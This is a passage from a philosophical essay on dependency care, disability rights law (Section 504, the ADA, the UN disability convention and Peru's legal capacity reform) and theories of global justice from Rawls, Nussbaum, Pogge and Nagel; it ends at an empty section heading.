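People who depend on care often worry more about getting too much of it than too little, so many disabled activists demand control over their own support. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* (2021) quotes Anita Silvers's 1995 warning that the structure of a caring relationship invites others to marginalise the dependent person. Kittay acknowledges this danger. She says that we also depend on farmers but rarely meet them, whereas a carer is present in the most private parts of someone's life and controls its smallest details.

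An incident from Sesha's early thirties shows how hard it can be to use that power well. Soon after she moved into a small group home, staff were wheeling her from the bathroom to her bedroom, wrapped in a towel, when the director came in and objected. The corridor was close to rooms that male residents and staff used, and the director thought this offended Sesha's dignity. She moved Sesha to a bedroom converted from an equipment room further back. Kittay was impressed, but she also asked what exactly the offence had been. Sesha may not have minded, and the director may have assumed she felt as another woman her age would.

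The director's guess did no harm, but a carer who guesses wrongly about pain or fear can do a great deal of harm. Clifford (2013), in *When Care and Violence Converge*, draws on Judith Butler's idea that people are partly opaque, even to themselves, and questions how well anyone can know another person's needs. Kittay answers that the person who receives care must be able to take it up, and that provisions which do not suit her are not care. The chapter of *Love's Labor* about Sesha's life is titled "Not My Way, Sesha. Your Way. Slowly." Kittay's requirement is a good standard for carers. But refusing to call bad treatment "care" does not stop it, and Anna would still need inspectors, or a friend from outside the home, to notice it.

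Kittay also argues that pretending the two people are equal would not help. She cites Annette Baier, who thought that treating the weak as equals often protects them but obscures the question of how to behave towards people with less power than ourselves. The carer does not always hold the power, however. *Care, Disability, and Violence* (2014) considers parents whose autistic children attack them, and criticises Kittay for exaggerating what carers can do and for assuming that dependents are always the vulnerable ones. A mother whose child attacks her needs protection herself, which is another reason for public support, though the support she needs is different from the income that Ruth lacks.

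### When the strong have never needed the weak

Suppose a very rich man has never depended on Anna and never will. Doulia still applies to him because somebody looked after him when he was a baby, and Kittay does not require that person to have been Anna. Every other adult, however powerful, also needed care as a baby.

He might object that he never asked to be cared for, or that his parents fed him out of love, so he owes strangers nothing for it. Under Engster's appeal to consistency, he would then have to say whether anyone would have wronged him by leaving him to die. If he says yes, he has admitted that a helpless person can have a claim.

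He could also reply that as a baby he was going to grow up and contribute, and Anna is not. The fact that everyone has been dependent does not refute this by itself. Kittay also has to show that the baby's claim came from his need and not from his prospects. Parents and nurses do not think their duties to a dying child end because the child has no future, which supports her view. But a determined contractarian could call this affection rather than duty.

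Goodin's principle avoids the difficulty because it does not depend on the past. Hume's powerless creatures had never looked after any human, and humans would never need them. But if our duties come from others' vulnerability to us, the helplessness that Hume thought put these creatures outside justice increases our responsibility for them. *Dependency Relations* (2020) compares Kittay with Hobbes, who also began from the fact that human bodies are easily hurt. Hobbes thought people had reason to make peace only when the danger was mutual, but Kittay's account requires only one person who is vulnerable and another who can help.

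The principle needs limits. A thief is vulnerable to the witness who can identify him, but she has no duty to protect him from arrest. So someone must decide which needs count, and a list like Nussbaum's would be one way. The strong also have to accept that vulnerability gives them duties, though their own interest doesn't require it. Ruth sees every day what happens to Anna if nobody comes, but the rich man may never meet anyone like Anna. If he feels no responsibility, Anna depends on the state being able to tax him.

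## The disability rights movement and the UN disability convention

If justice came only from bargaining, people who need more than they can produce would depend on others' kindness. Since the 1970s, however, disabled people in many countries have won rights they can enforce in court. Lawmakers may have accepted that justice required these rights, or disabled people and their allies may have had more bargaining power than philosophers assumed.

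### Barriers and control

In 1976 a small British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, argued that society disables people with impairments by needlessly shutting them out. The sociologist Mike Oliver, who was disabled himself, later named this idea the social model. The idea helped activists organise. A blind man and a woman who has had polio share no medical condition, so as patients they have little reason to campaign together. But if their main problem is that employers and architects ignore them both, they have the same opponents.

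The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the social model. In the minority group model, disabled people are in a situation like that of a racial minority facing discrimination, as when a restaurant owner turns away a man with cerebral palsy because he makes other diners uncomfortable. In the human variation model, disadvantage comes from a mismatch between people's bodies and their surroundings, which nobody need have intended, as when an owner would welcome the man but has three steps at the door. Replacing the steps costs money, while giving up a prejudice need not, so disabled people often had to ask for money as well as respect.

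Another part of the movement sought control over care. Ed Roberts, whom polio had left almost completely paralysed, enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1962. He lived in the campus hospital because the dormitories could not take the iron lung he slept in. In 1972 he and other disabled people set up the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley and ran it themselves. They used "independence" to mean directing the help they received, not doing without it. A woman who needs an assistant to dress her is independent if she decides when to get up and can dismiss the assistant. This definition partly answers Kittay's worry that praise of independence leaves out people who need care, but it does not help her daughter Sesha, who cannot hire or dismiss anyone.

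### The occupation over Section 504

In 1973 the US Congress passed the Rehabilitation Act, which was mostly about job training. A sentence near its end, Section 504, banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money. Congressional staff modelled it on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and disabled people had hardly campaigned for it.

The ban had little effect until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued regulations explaining what counted as discrimination. Officials delayed for years, even after a federal judge ruled in 1976 that they had to act. Joseph Califano, who became head of the department in 1977, ordered another review, and activists feared he would weaken the draft. On 5 April disabled protesters entered the department's offices in several cities. Most of the protests ended quickly, but in San Francisco more than a hundred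 people, led by Judith Heumann and Kitty Cone, stayed for over three weeks.

Some of the occupiers needed help to turn over at night, and went without their usual equipment and carers. The Black Panther Party, which had a member among them, brought hot meals. A machinists' union helped a delegation that travelled to Washington to press Califano to sign the regulations. He signed them on 28 April, without the changes the protesters had feared.

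The occupiers could not damage the government economically, but officials could hardly drag people from their wheelchairs in front of television cameras without disgracing themselves. Unlike Hume's powerless creatures, the protesters could make others feel their resentment, partly because they were physically vulnerable. This tactic works only if the public already thinks it would be wrong to hurt the protesters.

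### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Section 504 did not apply to businesses that took no federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1990, extended the ban on discrimination to most private employers and to businesses open to the public, such as shops and restaurants.

Under the act, an employer must make reasonable accommodation for a disabled worker, for example by changing her hours or providing a sign-language interpreter. The encyclopedia points out that American law generally treats a failure to do so as discrimination, not as a failure to compensate someone for a defect. It compares this with accommodating a worker's religion, which is not regarded as compensation either. But the law excuses employers and businesses from changes that would impose an undue burden, so cost still limits what disabled people can claim. It is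 also unclear how much respect the law requires. A restaurant might save money by bringing wheelchair users in through the service entrance, but they could reasonably feel treated as second-class customers.

In March 1990, while the Americans with Disabilities Act was still before the House of Representatives, dozens of protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. The final votes were 377 to 28 in the House and 91 to 6 in the Senate. Majorities this large are hard to attribute to fear of disabled voters alone, although Congress counted some 43 million disabled Americans. Some lawmakers had personal reasons to support the bill. Tom Harkin, its chief Senate sponsor, had a deaf brother.

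Supporters also appealed to mutual advantage. Congress declared in the act that discrimination cost the country billions of dollars by keeping disabled people dependent and out of work. That is a good reason to hire a deaf accountant, but not to spend money on Anna, who will never work.

### Drafting the convention

A committee of the UN General Assembly negotiated the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* in eight sessions between 2002 and 2006. The group that prepared the first draft included 27 governments and 12 non-governmental organisations, most of them run by disabled people, and the organisations' representatives debated the text with the diplomats. A coalition called the International Disability Caucus proposed wording throughout the later sessions. Only governments could vote, so disabled people's organisations had to persuade them. The assembly adopted the convention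 in December 2006, and it came into force in May 2008.

The drafters put much of the social model into Article 1 of the convention, where disabled people include those with long-term impairments that hinder their participation "in interaction with various barriers". Governments that join must consult disabled people's organisations on laws and policies that affect disabled people. These governments can introduce economic and social rights gradually, as far as their resources allow.

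Four articles are particularly important for people whom others can easily dominate. Article 12 commits governments to recognising that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Article 19 gives disabled people the right to choose where and with whom they live, and requires governments to provide services that make this possible, such as personal assistance. Article 29 guarantees the right to vote by secret ballot and to stand for office. Article 33 requires each country to set up independent monitoring of its record and to involve disabled people in that monitoring.

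*UN CRPD Ratification Status by Country* (Langtree 2014, updated 2026) lists 194 parties to the convention, including the European Union. Tonga became the newest on 4 September 2026. The only UN member states that are not parties are Tajikistan and the United States, which have both signed the convention but not ratified it. Ratification in the United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a vote in December 2012 fell short. Disabled Americans rely on domestic laws instead, so a country's absence from the list does not mean that it gives disabled people few rights.

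Mutual advantage explains the convention poorly, because a government gains almost nothing from the way other governments treat their own disabled citizens. But a government can join without doing much at home. Only 110 parties have accepted the separate protocol that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. Some governments accept only part of the convention. Tonga, for example, attached reservations and declarations on legal capacity, political participation and other matters, as the International Disability Alliance notes in *IDA welcomes the Kingdom of Tonga's historic ratification* (2026).

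### Who decides for a disabled person

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to act on them. A woman who owns a house but cannot sell it without a guardian's signature has only the first part. Mental capacity refers to a person's decision-making skills. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities told governments that poor decision-making skills, real or supposed, never justify taking away legal capacity.

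The committee found that governments remove legal capacity in three ways. Some rely on a diagnosis, such as schizophrenia. Others look at the outcome of a decision, and might intervene if a man sells his car for far less than it is worth. Others use a functional test of whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The committee rejected all three, including the functional test, which many lawyers consider fair because it concerns a particular decision and not a label. It objected that officials apply the test in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that using it means assuming they can see accurately into someone else's mind. For example, a man with Down syndrome may lose the right to sign a mortgage if he can't explain it, though few banks check whether their other customers understand theirs.

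The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds that governments must abolish guardianship and replace it with supported decision-making, starting at once. Offering support alongside guardianship is not enough. For example, a bank might provide a contract in plain language, or a friend might explain what an operation involves. The person chooses her supporters and can dismiss them, and she keeps the right to take risks and make mistakes. Outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes.

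Not all governments accept this interpretation, and the committee's comments do not bind them as the treaty does. Article 12 does not mention guardianship. It requires safeguards to ensure that measures relating to legal capacity respect the person's wishes and last for the shortest time possible. When they ratified the convention, Canada and Australia declared that they understood it to allow others to decide for a person in some circumstances. The committee has continued to argue for its interpretation. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) lists the committee's recommendations on Article 12 to countries from Tunisia in 2010 to North Korea in 2025.

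### People who can express no will

The obvious objection is that some people cannot decide for themselves, however much support they have. A man in a coma cannot choose between two operations. Anna shows whom she likes and what frightens her, but nobody can explain a lease to her. Somebody else must make these decisions, even if that person is called a supporter.

The committee replies that if nobody can determine a person's wishes after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their own view of her best interests. The two standards can lead to different decisions. Suppose Anna could move to a home with better medical care, but would lose the carers she has known for years. A guardian who looked only at her health would move her, but a supporter who had seen how strangers frighten her might conclude that she would rather stay.

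Peru's civil code lists evidence that a supporter should use, including the person's life history, what she expressed in similar situations and what people she trusts know about her. Such evidence works well for someone who became ill late in life, but it gives little guidance about a person who has been profoundly disabled since birth and faces a choice unlike anything in her experience. A supporter who concludes that she would want to avoid pain is probably right, but a guardian acting in her best interests would reach the same conclusion.

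The Peruvian legal scholars Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho support Article 12 but accept part of the objection. In *La capacidad jurídica en la jurisprudencia peruana* (2023), they think a court may exceptionally impose a supporter on someone who needs to carry out a legal act but cannot understand what it is. The supporter would make the decision and carry it out, but they maintain that he would still differ from a guardian because he must follow the person's will and preferences. This seems right if the person has preferences that bear on the decision. Otherwise the difference is mostly in name, and the new name carries a risk. If a supporter sells Anna's house and the records describe the sale as her own choice, other people may be less likely to question it.

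### Voting through a surrogate

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that no one should lose the vote because of limited decision-making ability. Under Article 29, disabled voters can ask a person of their own choice to help them vote. Anna would therefore keep her right to vote but could not use it, because she does not know what an election is and cannot ask for help.

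Nussbaum would let a guardian vote on Anna's behalf, because she thinks a society that leaves Anna without a vote fails to treat her as an equal citizen. This conflicts with the committee's approach, because a guardian who picks a candidate for Anna is making the kind of substituted decision the committee wants to end.

Surrogate voting would give Anna some of the bargaining power she lacks. If 500 people like her lived in a district where 300 votes decided the election, candidates would have reason to ask these people's guardians about the quality of residential care. But a guardian might cast Anna's vote for whoever promised to cut his own taxes, which would in practice give him two votes, and with a secret ballot nobody could find out. Nussbaum's proposal protects Anna's interests only as well as her guardian does. A lawsuit or an inspection of her home could do more for her, since other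 people can check the result.

### Peru after guardianship

Peru went further than most countries in following the committee's advice. Until 2018 its courts could declare people legally incapable if they were "deprived of discernment" or, in the civil code's words, "mentally retarded". Such a declaration could leave people unable to vote, open a bank account, marry, sign an employment contract or consent to medical treatment, according to the Peruvian government's *Estrategia para la adecuada implementación del sistema de apoyos y salvaguardias* (2024).

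Peru's Legislative Decree 1384, published on 4 September 2018, recognised the full legal capacity of all disabled adults and ended guardianship on grounds of disability. An adult may now choose supporters, who cannot act as her representatives unless she or a judge expressly allows it. According to Mad in America's *Peruvian Legal Capacity Reform*, courts can still appoint guardians for some people, including those with drug or alcohol addictions and those in a coma who had not named a supporter beforehand. The exception for comas suggests that the drafters saw merit in the objection about people who cannot express any will.

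Vasquez (2019), in *The Peruvian Legal capacity reform*, attributes the reform to organised and diverse civil society groups, alliances that included the government, and good use of political opportunities. Campaigners won a general disability law in 2012. Congress set up a committee to review the civil code in 2014, and a multi-party bill followed in 2016. As the disability organisation SODIS explains in *Legislative Decree No 1384* (2018), the government finally issued the reform by decree, under powers that Congress had delegated to it, without a vote on the reform itself.

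Judges have been slower to change. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho examined 34 rulings from roughly the first three years, in which courts restored people's legal capacity and appointed supporters. They argue that other people still generally made decisions for the person, and that courts had mostly just replaced the word "guardian" with "supporter". They blame judges and other officials for misunderstanding the law. Their analysis is qualitative, and 34 rulings cannot establish how common the problem is nationwide. Rulings also cannot show how many people now open bank accounts or marry without going to court.

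The government's 2024 strategy also suggests the work is far from finished. Six years after the decree, the government assigned ministries, courts and local governments the tasks of restoring legal capacity to disabled people, giving them access to supporters, and training judges and notaries.

### Why the movement succeeded

Section 504 allows a rough comparison between the same law without organised pressure and with it. Congress created the right in 1973 although disabled people had barely asked for it, which is difficult to explain by their bargaining power. Officials then issued no regulations for almost four years, until they did so during an activists' occupation. The regulations might have come anyway, because a court had already ordered the department to act and a new administration had taken office, but the activists reasonably feared that they would be weaker.

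Nearly every government has endorsed the convention, but far fewer allow their citizens to complain under it. Peru rewrote its civil code, but its judges often carried on as before. It seems fairly easy to persuade lawmakers that disabled people have a claim of justice, at least when the promise requires little of them. Getting officials to spend money or give up control usually takes lawsuits, publicity and persistent organised groups.

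The two explanations are also hard to separate. The San Francisco occupiers had power partly because the public would have considered it shameful to remove them by force, and a judge can order a government to act only if there is already a law to enforce. People feel shame about mistreating someone only if they think she is owed better. Someone who believes that all justice rests on bargaining therefore can't treat shame as just another penalty the weak can impose without relying on the moral belief that bargaining was meant to replace.

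Most leaders of the movement were adults who could argue, vote and sue. Their success is good evidence that theorists underestimated the bargaining power of many disabled people, but weaker evidence that they underestimated Anna's. She gained legal rights because other people included her in their demands. They had some selfish reason to do so, since any test of mental ability that excluded Anna might one day exclude them or their relatives. But campaigners could have asked for a low threshold that nearly all of them would pass. Those who supported the committee's interpretation of Article 12 asked for no threshold at all, which looks more like a conviction about justice than a bargain. Because Anna could not protest if a judge gave someone a guardian's powers under a different title, her rights depend on other people continuing to press for them.

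## Foreigners and the contract between states

Disabled people won most of their rights from their own governments, which they could vote out, embarrass or take to court. People in poor countries have few such ways to influence the foreign governments whose decisions affect them. If Congress subsidises American cotton growers and the world price falls, a cotton farmer in Mali loses income but cannot vote in American elections.

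Differences in wealth between countries have grown enormously since Hume's time. *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality* (Nussbaum 2005) quotes United Nations estimates that average income in the richest country was about three times that in the poorest in 1820, 35 times in 1950, 44 times in 1973 and 72 times in 1992. Nussbaum's figures for 2001 put output per person at $34,320 in the United States and $470 in Sierra Leone, a ratio of 73 to 1. A child born in Sweden could expect to live 79.9 years, and a child born in Sierra Leone 34.5.

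Sierra Leone was then at the end of a civil war, and life expectancy there has since risen to about 60. Ratios between the richest and poorest countries also leave out the countries in between, including China and India, where incomes have grown quickly. But the country where a child is born still greatly affects how long and how well that child is likely to live.

### A contract in two stages

Most social contract theorists imagine individuals agreeing to live together in one state. Kant added a second agreement, between states. He thought states with no common law over them were in the same lawless condition as individuals without a government, and that they too had a duty to leave it. In *Perpetual Peace* he settled for a voluntary federation that could not coerce its members, because each state already had its own lawful constitution.

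Rawls adopted this two-stage contract in *A Theory of Justice*. Citizens first choose principles for their own society, which he treats as a closed system. Representatives of different societies then meet behind a second veil of ignorance, where they do not know how powerful their own country is, so nobody can press for rules that suit great powers. Rawls expected them to choose the familiar rules of international law, such as keeping treaties, leaving other nations to govern themselves and going to war only in self-defence.

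### The Law of Peoples

Rawls developed this sketch in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). The parties now represent "peoples", groups that share a government, common sympathies and a moral character. He avoided the word "state" because states have traditionally claimed a right to go to war for their own interests.

Liberal peoples agree on the principles first. "Decent hierarchical" peoples, who respect basic human rights and consult their members but do not give them equal political rights, then endorse the same principles in a separate session. Rawls leaves out "outlaw states", which violate human rights, and "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions and skills, and often the resources, to govern themselves well.

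Six of Rawls's eight principles are established rules about independence, treaties and war. The other two require peoples to honour human rights and to assist burdened societies. His short list of human rights includes freedom from slavery and mass murder, and some liberty of conscience, but not free speech or a right to education.

The lecture notes *Global Justice* (2003) explain that the duty of assistance ends once a people has decent or just institutions, and that inequalities between peoples need no special justification. Suppose a poor country needs help to train judges and run honest elections. Once it can manage without help, richer peoples have done their duty, even if they remain thirty times as wealthy.

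Rawls therefore did not apply the difference principle between peoples. He thought a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and on how honest and hard-working its members are. His examples were Japan, which had prospered with few natural resources, and Argentina, which had done badly despite having many. He also imagined two countries that begin equally rich. One industrialises and saves, the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, but a global difference principle with no cut-off might require payments for as long as the gap lasted. Pogge notes in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994) that Rawls also had practical worries about administration and the dangers of a world government.

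Rawls's duty of assistance still demands a good deal from wealthy societies. According to *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?*, many of his critics agree that fulfilling it would end much of global poverty.

Rawls's example of the two countries is less convincing, because a child born in the leisurely country did not choose its economic policy. Within a single society, he does not let a child's opportunities depend on how much her parents chose to save. He needs a reason to treat a whole people's choices differently, and in the example he assumes there is one.

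### Are nations rough equals?

Nussbaum objects that nations are far from equal in power. She says that the G8, a group of eight major industrial powers, effectively dominated the rest. Her examples of countries that qualify for Rawls's contract, as democracies that respect human rights, include India, Bangladesh, Turkey and South Africa. In 2001 their output per person ranged from $1,610 in Bangladesh to $11,290 in South Africa.

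Nussbaum argues that if Rawls admits poor democracies to the contract between states, he can no longer explain the contract by mutual advantage, because rich countries gain too little from treating such poor countries as equals. If he leaves them out, he has to class them as burdened societies, although they do not need help to develop democratic institutions. She compares their position with that of disabled people, whose claims Rawls also postpones until others have chosen the basic principles.

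But income per person is a poor measure of a country's power. India has nuclear weapons and more than a billion people, so other countries cannot safely ignore it. Luxembourg is very rich but could not resist an invasion by any of its neighbours. Sierra Leone is a better example for Nussbaum because it is both poor and weak.

Rawls could also admit all four democracies without much difficulty. The second veil hides each country's wealth and strength from its representative, and Rawls describes peoples as having a moral character and being able to want fair terms for their own sake. This would explain why they cooperate with a poor democracy, but it makes their failure to discuss poverty harder to explain. Nussbaum points out that representatives who did not know which country was theirs would want to make sure that poverty did not cripple any country.

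### Fixed borders and closed societies

Nussbaum thinks that by treating each society's institutions as already settled, Rawls avoids discussing whether rich countries should share their wealth with poorer ones. A rich country that had to share its wealth would need to reconsider its own taxes and spending, but these are no longer open to question by the second stage, the contract between states.

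Nussbaum considers the assumption that societies are self-sufficient even worse. Poor countries depend heavily on trade agreements, multinational companies and the policies of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Mali could have honest courts and excellent schools and still be unable to restore the price of its cotton. She accepts that good government matters, but says this does not settle what is fair. Rawls would not defend unjust institutions at home by pointing out that some poor families get by through thrift.

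She makes a similar complaint about migration. Rawls says that people would not need to migrate if every country had decent institutions. He lists persecution, famine and population pressure among the causes of migration, but does not mention that people also move because wages are much higher elsewhere.

Treaties can change domestic institutions. Peru rewrote its civil code after joining the UN disability convention, and the UN convention on discrimination against women requires many countries to change their laws on marriage and divorce. Rawls's principles allow a people to change its own laws by agreement with others, so Nussbaum goes too far when she concludes that, on his view, countries should not ratify such treaties. His theory implies only that justice does not require such changes, which is still a serious weakness if existing laws treat women as inferior.

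### People whose governments do not speak for them

A contract between states also depends on who represents each state. If women cannot vote in a country, a representative of its institutions is unlikely to speak for them. Nussbaum considers a representative who defends everybody's real interests while the unjust institutions stay in place, but finds this too remote from reality to be useful.

Rawls improves matters in *The Law of Peoples* by excluding governments that violate basic human rights. But he admits decent hierarchical peoples as full members, even if they give women or religious minorities fewer rights. He compares this to a liberal society's toleration of illiberal religions. Nussbaum replies that a woman in a liberal society can leave her church, whereas most people cannot easily leave their country. Rawls's toleration therefore protects the dominant group in a hierarchical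 society at the expense of the society's other members.

Rawls feared that refusing to recognise such societies as equals would encourage others to interfere with them. Nussbaum answers that we can hold every country to the same standard without having a right to enforce it. She would criticise India for its unequal property laws and would direct aid to projects for poor women, but she would not impose sanctions on a functioning democracy. She regards apartheid South Africa differently because it excluded most of its population from government.

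In practice, this brings Nussbaum fairly close to Rawls, but they still disagree about what the woman with fewer rights can claim. Nussbaum would say the woman has the same claims as anyone else, even if foreigners should not use force to secure them.

### One original position for the whole world

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, two philosophers influenced by Rawls, proposed a single original position for everyone in the world. The parties represent individuals and do not know which country they will live in. Both regard nationality as a matter of luck, like race or parental wealth. Pogge observes that it hardly matters whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but matters a great deal whether she is born a Mexican or an American citizen.

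Beitz and Pogge both conclude that the parties would arrange the world economy to benefit the worst-off people anywhere. Beitz compares natural resources to natural talents, which nobody deserves, and argues that countries should not simply keep the resources under their soil. Pogge suggests that the parties would begin with all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and an effective right to emigrate.

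In his 1994 article, Pogge argues that even representatives of peoples could accept some limits on global inequality. He proposes a global resources tax, under which each country would own its resources but pay a tax on whatever it extracted. Saudi Arabia would pay the tax on its oil, and importers such as Japan would bear part of the cost through higher prices. The money would go to the governments of the poorest countries as an entitlement, in amounts based on income per person and population. If a government stole the money, UN agencies or charities might be able to spend it on the poor instead. Governments would collect the tax themselves, so the scheme would not need a world government.

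Pogge's tax is evidence against Nussbaum's claim that a two-stage contract rules out serious redistribution. Each country could keep its basic institutions and decide how to raise the money. If this is right, Rawls did not have to leave economic inequality out of the contract between peoples.

Nussbaum thinks a single global contract is much better than Rawls's two-stage contract, but she finds it incomplete. If the parties do not know which century they live in, they cannot make rules for multinational companies or the internet. She also asks whether they could abolish states, and whether they measure people's positions by income or by human rights. *Justice across Borders* argues that neither a single global contract nor separate national ones can do justice to the many different relations that people have across borders.

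Nussbaum's most serious question is what the global contract is for. Individuals are not rough equals either, even at birth, since a mother's hunger or HIV infection can harm her child in the womb. Beitz and Pogge want to include everyone regardless of power, so in her view they must give up mutual advantage and appeal to human fellowship and respect. Her argument shows that they have moved away from the contract tradition, but not that they are wrong about what people owe one another. They can drop the requirement of rough equality and rely on a veil that hides each party's strength, as Richardson does for disability.

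### Responsibility without a world state

Nussbaum's own proposal begins with the capability thresholds, which she thinks humanity as a whole must secure for everyone. She takes the idea of fellowship from Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist who thought that people naturally want to live together peacefully and do not pursue only their own good. She argues that people within a country can hand this shared duty to their government.

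Nussbaum does not want a world state to take it over. She doubts that one could be accountable to so many people with different languages and cultures, and nobody outside could help if it became a tyranny. She also values national sovereignty because it lets people make their own laws. She therefore divides responsibility among existing institutions according to ten principles:

1. Every government must do all it can for its own people.
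2. Outsiders should respect national sovereignty and use coercion only in exceptional cases.
3. Rich countries should give a substantial share of their income to poorer ones.
4. Multinational companies should support education, good working conditions and the environment wherever they operate.
5. The main rules of the world economy must be fair to poor countries.
6. The world needs a thin and decentralised system of governance with some power of enforcement, including a criminal court, labour and environmental standards, and limited global taxes.
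7. All institutions and individuals should pay particular attention to the most disadvantaged people in each country.
8. Care for people who are ill, old or disabled should be a priority, and women should not have to sacrifice their own lives to provide it.
9. Governments should protect families but intervene when, for example, parents neglect their daughters.
10. Everyone should support education.

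In her lecture Nussbaum suggests that rich countries give 1 per cent of their national output, a figure she admits is arbitrary. For the United States in 2001, that would have been about $343 per person, nearly three-quarters of what Sierra Leone produced per person in a year. Gasper (2006) reports in *Cosmopolitan Presumptions?* that she raised the figure to 2 per cent in *Frontiers of Justice*. He thinks she would have done better to ask how much it would cost to bring everyone up to the thresholds. He expects that to be far less than 2 per cent if the world economy were fair.

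The political scientist Zoya Hasan, whom Gasper quotes, doubts that such a thin system could make the economy fair. She argues that the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization already concentrate economic decisions in a few hands. Weak and scattered institutions might struggle to restrain them.

### A duty that everyone shares

A duty assigned to all of humanity may in practice bind no one. If humanity owes a girl in Sierra Leone an education and no school opens, it is hard to say who has wronged her, because humanity as a whole cannot meet, vote or hire a teacher. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has urged theorists to say which agents must act against poverty. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, she prefers to begin with obligations rather than rights, partly because people disagree about whether human rights include rights to welfare.

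Nussbaum replies that we can know what the girl needs before we know who should provide it. As Gasper explains her view, basic needs are clearer than the duties to meet them, and any idea of a duty depends on an idea of what people need or are entitled to. It would be odd to deny the girl's claim to schooling until economists have agreed on who should pay.

She also treats "everyone" as only the start of an answer. Under her first principle the girl's own government is responsible, so it is to blame if it could have opened a school and did not. If it cannot afford one, under her other principles the girl has a claim on rich countries, on companies that operate in the girl's country and on the institutions that set the rules of trade.

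They do not say how much each of these owes. Suppose ten equally rich countries must together provide 100 units of aid, and three refuse to pay. If the other seven give 10 units each, poor countries get 30 units too little. To make up the difference, each of the seven would have to give about 14.3 units. Nussbaum's complaint that private charity is unfair to generous people then applies to governments too.

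A resources tax like Pogge's, which Nussbaum supports, would settle each country's share. But someone would still have to collect from a powerful country that refused to pay, and she acknowledges that no authority over the whole system can enforce the division of duties. The global taxes and labour standards she proposes would help only if the strongest countries accepted them, willingly or under pressure from others.

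Nussbaum's reply therefore shows that the girl has a claim and that particular institutions can be at fault for ignoring it, though she may have no way to make a foreign government pay. Nussbaum sees this gap as a reason to build better institutions. But the philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks foreigners do not owe the girl socioeconomic justice without a common sovereign.

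## Nagel's view that justice applies only within a state

Nagel thinks foreigners should feed the girl in Sierra Leone if she is starving, but he denies that they owe her a fair share of what the world produces. He argued this in lectures at Yale Law School in 2004 and published the argument a year later as *The Problem of Global Justice* (in Spanish, *El problema de la justicia global*, 2015). He says only that his view is probably correct, because he agrees with Beitz and Pogge that nationality is a matter of luck. He also admits that the view suits people in rich countries very well, though that does not make it false.

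Nagel thinks people have duties of socioeconomic justice to each other only once they share a state. He calls this the political conception of justice, and he opposes cosmopolitanism, the view that everyone owes fair treatment to everyone else and that states are tools for providing it. Supporters of either view can accept Hobbes's point that justice needs a government to enforce it, so global justice would need a global sovereign. A cosmopolitan regrets that there isn't one, but on Nagel's view its absence is not an injustice.

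### Why membership matters

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Inequalities that come from luck are unjust only among people who stand in a particular relationship.
2. A state creates that relationship by coercing its members and claiming to act in their name.
3. Its members can therefore demand a justification for the inequalities it creates or permits.
4. No global body stands in that relationship to everyone.
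5. So people in different states do not owe one another socioeconomic justice.

Nagel takes the first premise from Rawls, who objected to inequalities of birth among people living under the same coercive institutions. Nationality is also a matter of luck, so on this view one kind of luck determines who may object to inequalities caused by other kinds. Nagel finds this surprising but not inconsistent.

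A bus driver in Ohio illustrates the second and third premises. She never chose to be an American, and the government will punish her if she does not pay her taxes. It also treats her as one of the people it acts for. If the United States has to compensate another country for some harm, she must help pay, even if she did nothing wrong. Nagel thinks this double role, as a subject of the law and supposedly one of its authors, gives her "standing to ask why" the schools in the next district are so much better. The government cannot answer that she agreed to the rules, because she was never free to refuse them.

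Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, questions what responsibility for a society's rules has to do with reducing the effects of luck. The government might tell the driver that she is far better off than in a lawless country. Nagel replies that an institution people cannot decline to join must offer them better terms than a voluntary one. That is plausible, but it does not prove that the better terms must include equal opportunity or a limit on economic inequality. Nagel relies largely on Rawls for that claim.

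The fourth premise covers bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The organization's rules affect a coffee grower in Brazil, but Nagel sees them as a bargain between governments, each of which answers to its own citizens. Nobody enforces them in the name of all the world's coffee growers and drinkers.

### What people owe to outsiders

Nagel thinks everyone has some rights against everyone else, whether or not they share institutions. These include rights against violence and slavery, and rights to freedom of speech and religion. He also thinks people have a humanitarian duty to rescue others from severe need when this does not require a serious sacrifice of their own aims. He cites figures from Pogge showing that almost 20 per cent of the world's people then lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15 per cent in rich economies averaged $75. He calls this a disaster on humanitarian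 grounds alone, and considers relieving it more urgent than working out what global justice means.

A humanitarian duty depends on how badly off someone is, while justice depends on how people's positions compare and what causes the difference. Suppose people in one country have $40,000 a year each, and people in another have $3,000, just enough to keep them out of severe need. The richer people would have no humanitarian duty to share, even if their own incomes doubled. If both groups belonged to the same state, the poorer people could demand a justification for the gap and for any increase in it.

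So the girl in Sierra Leone can claim food and medicine from people abroad who can provide them. Her claim to schooling is weaker, because Nagel's examples of severe need are hunger and early death from preventable disease, and he says people can demand equal opportunity only from their own state. Nussbaum's thresholds would give her a claim to education against humanity as a whole.

Nagel softens his view in two ways. He thinks a government that helps keep an unjust foreign regime in power commits a secondary offence against justice. He also thinks governments should show humane restraint when they bargain over trade, and he calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers if this shuts out products from poor ones. On this view, the cotton farmer in Mali can complain of indecency but not of unfair shares.

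### Missing institutions and missing power

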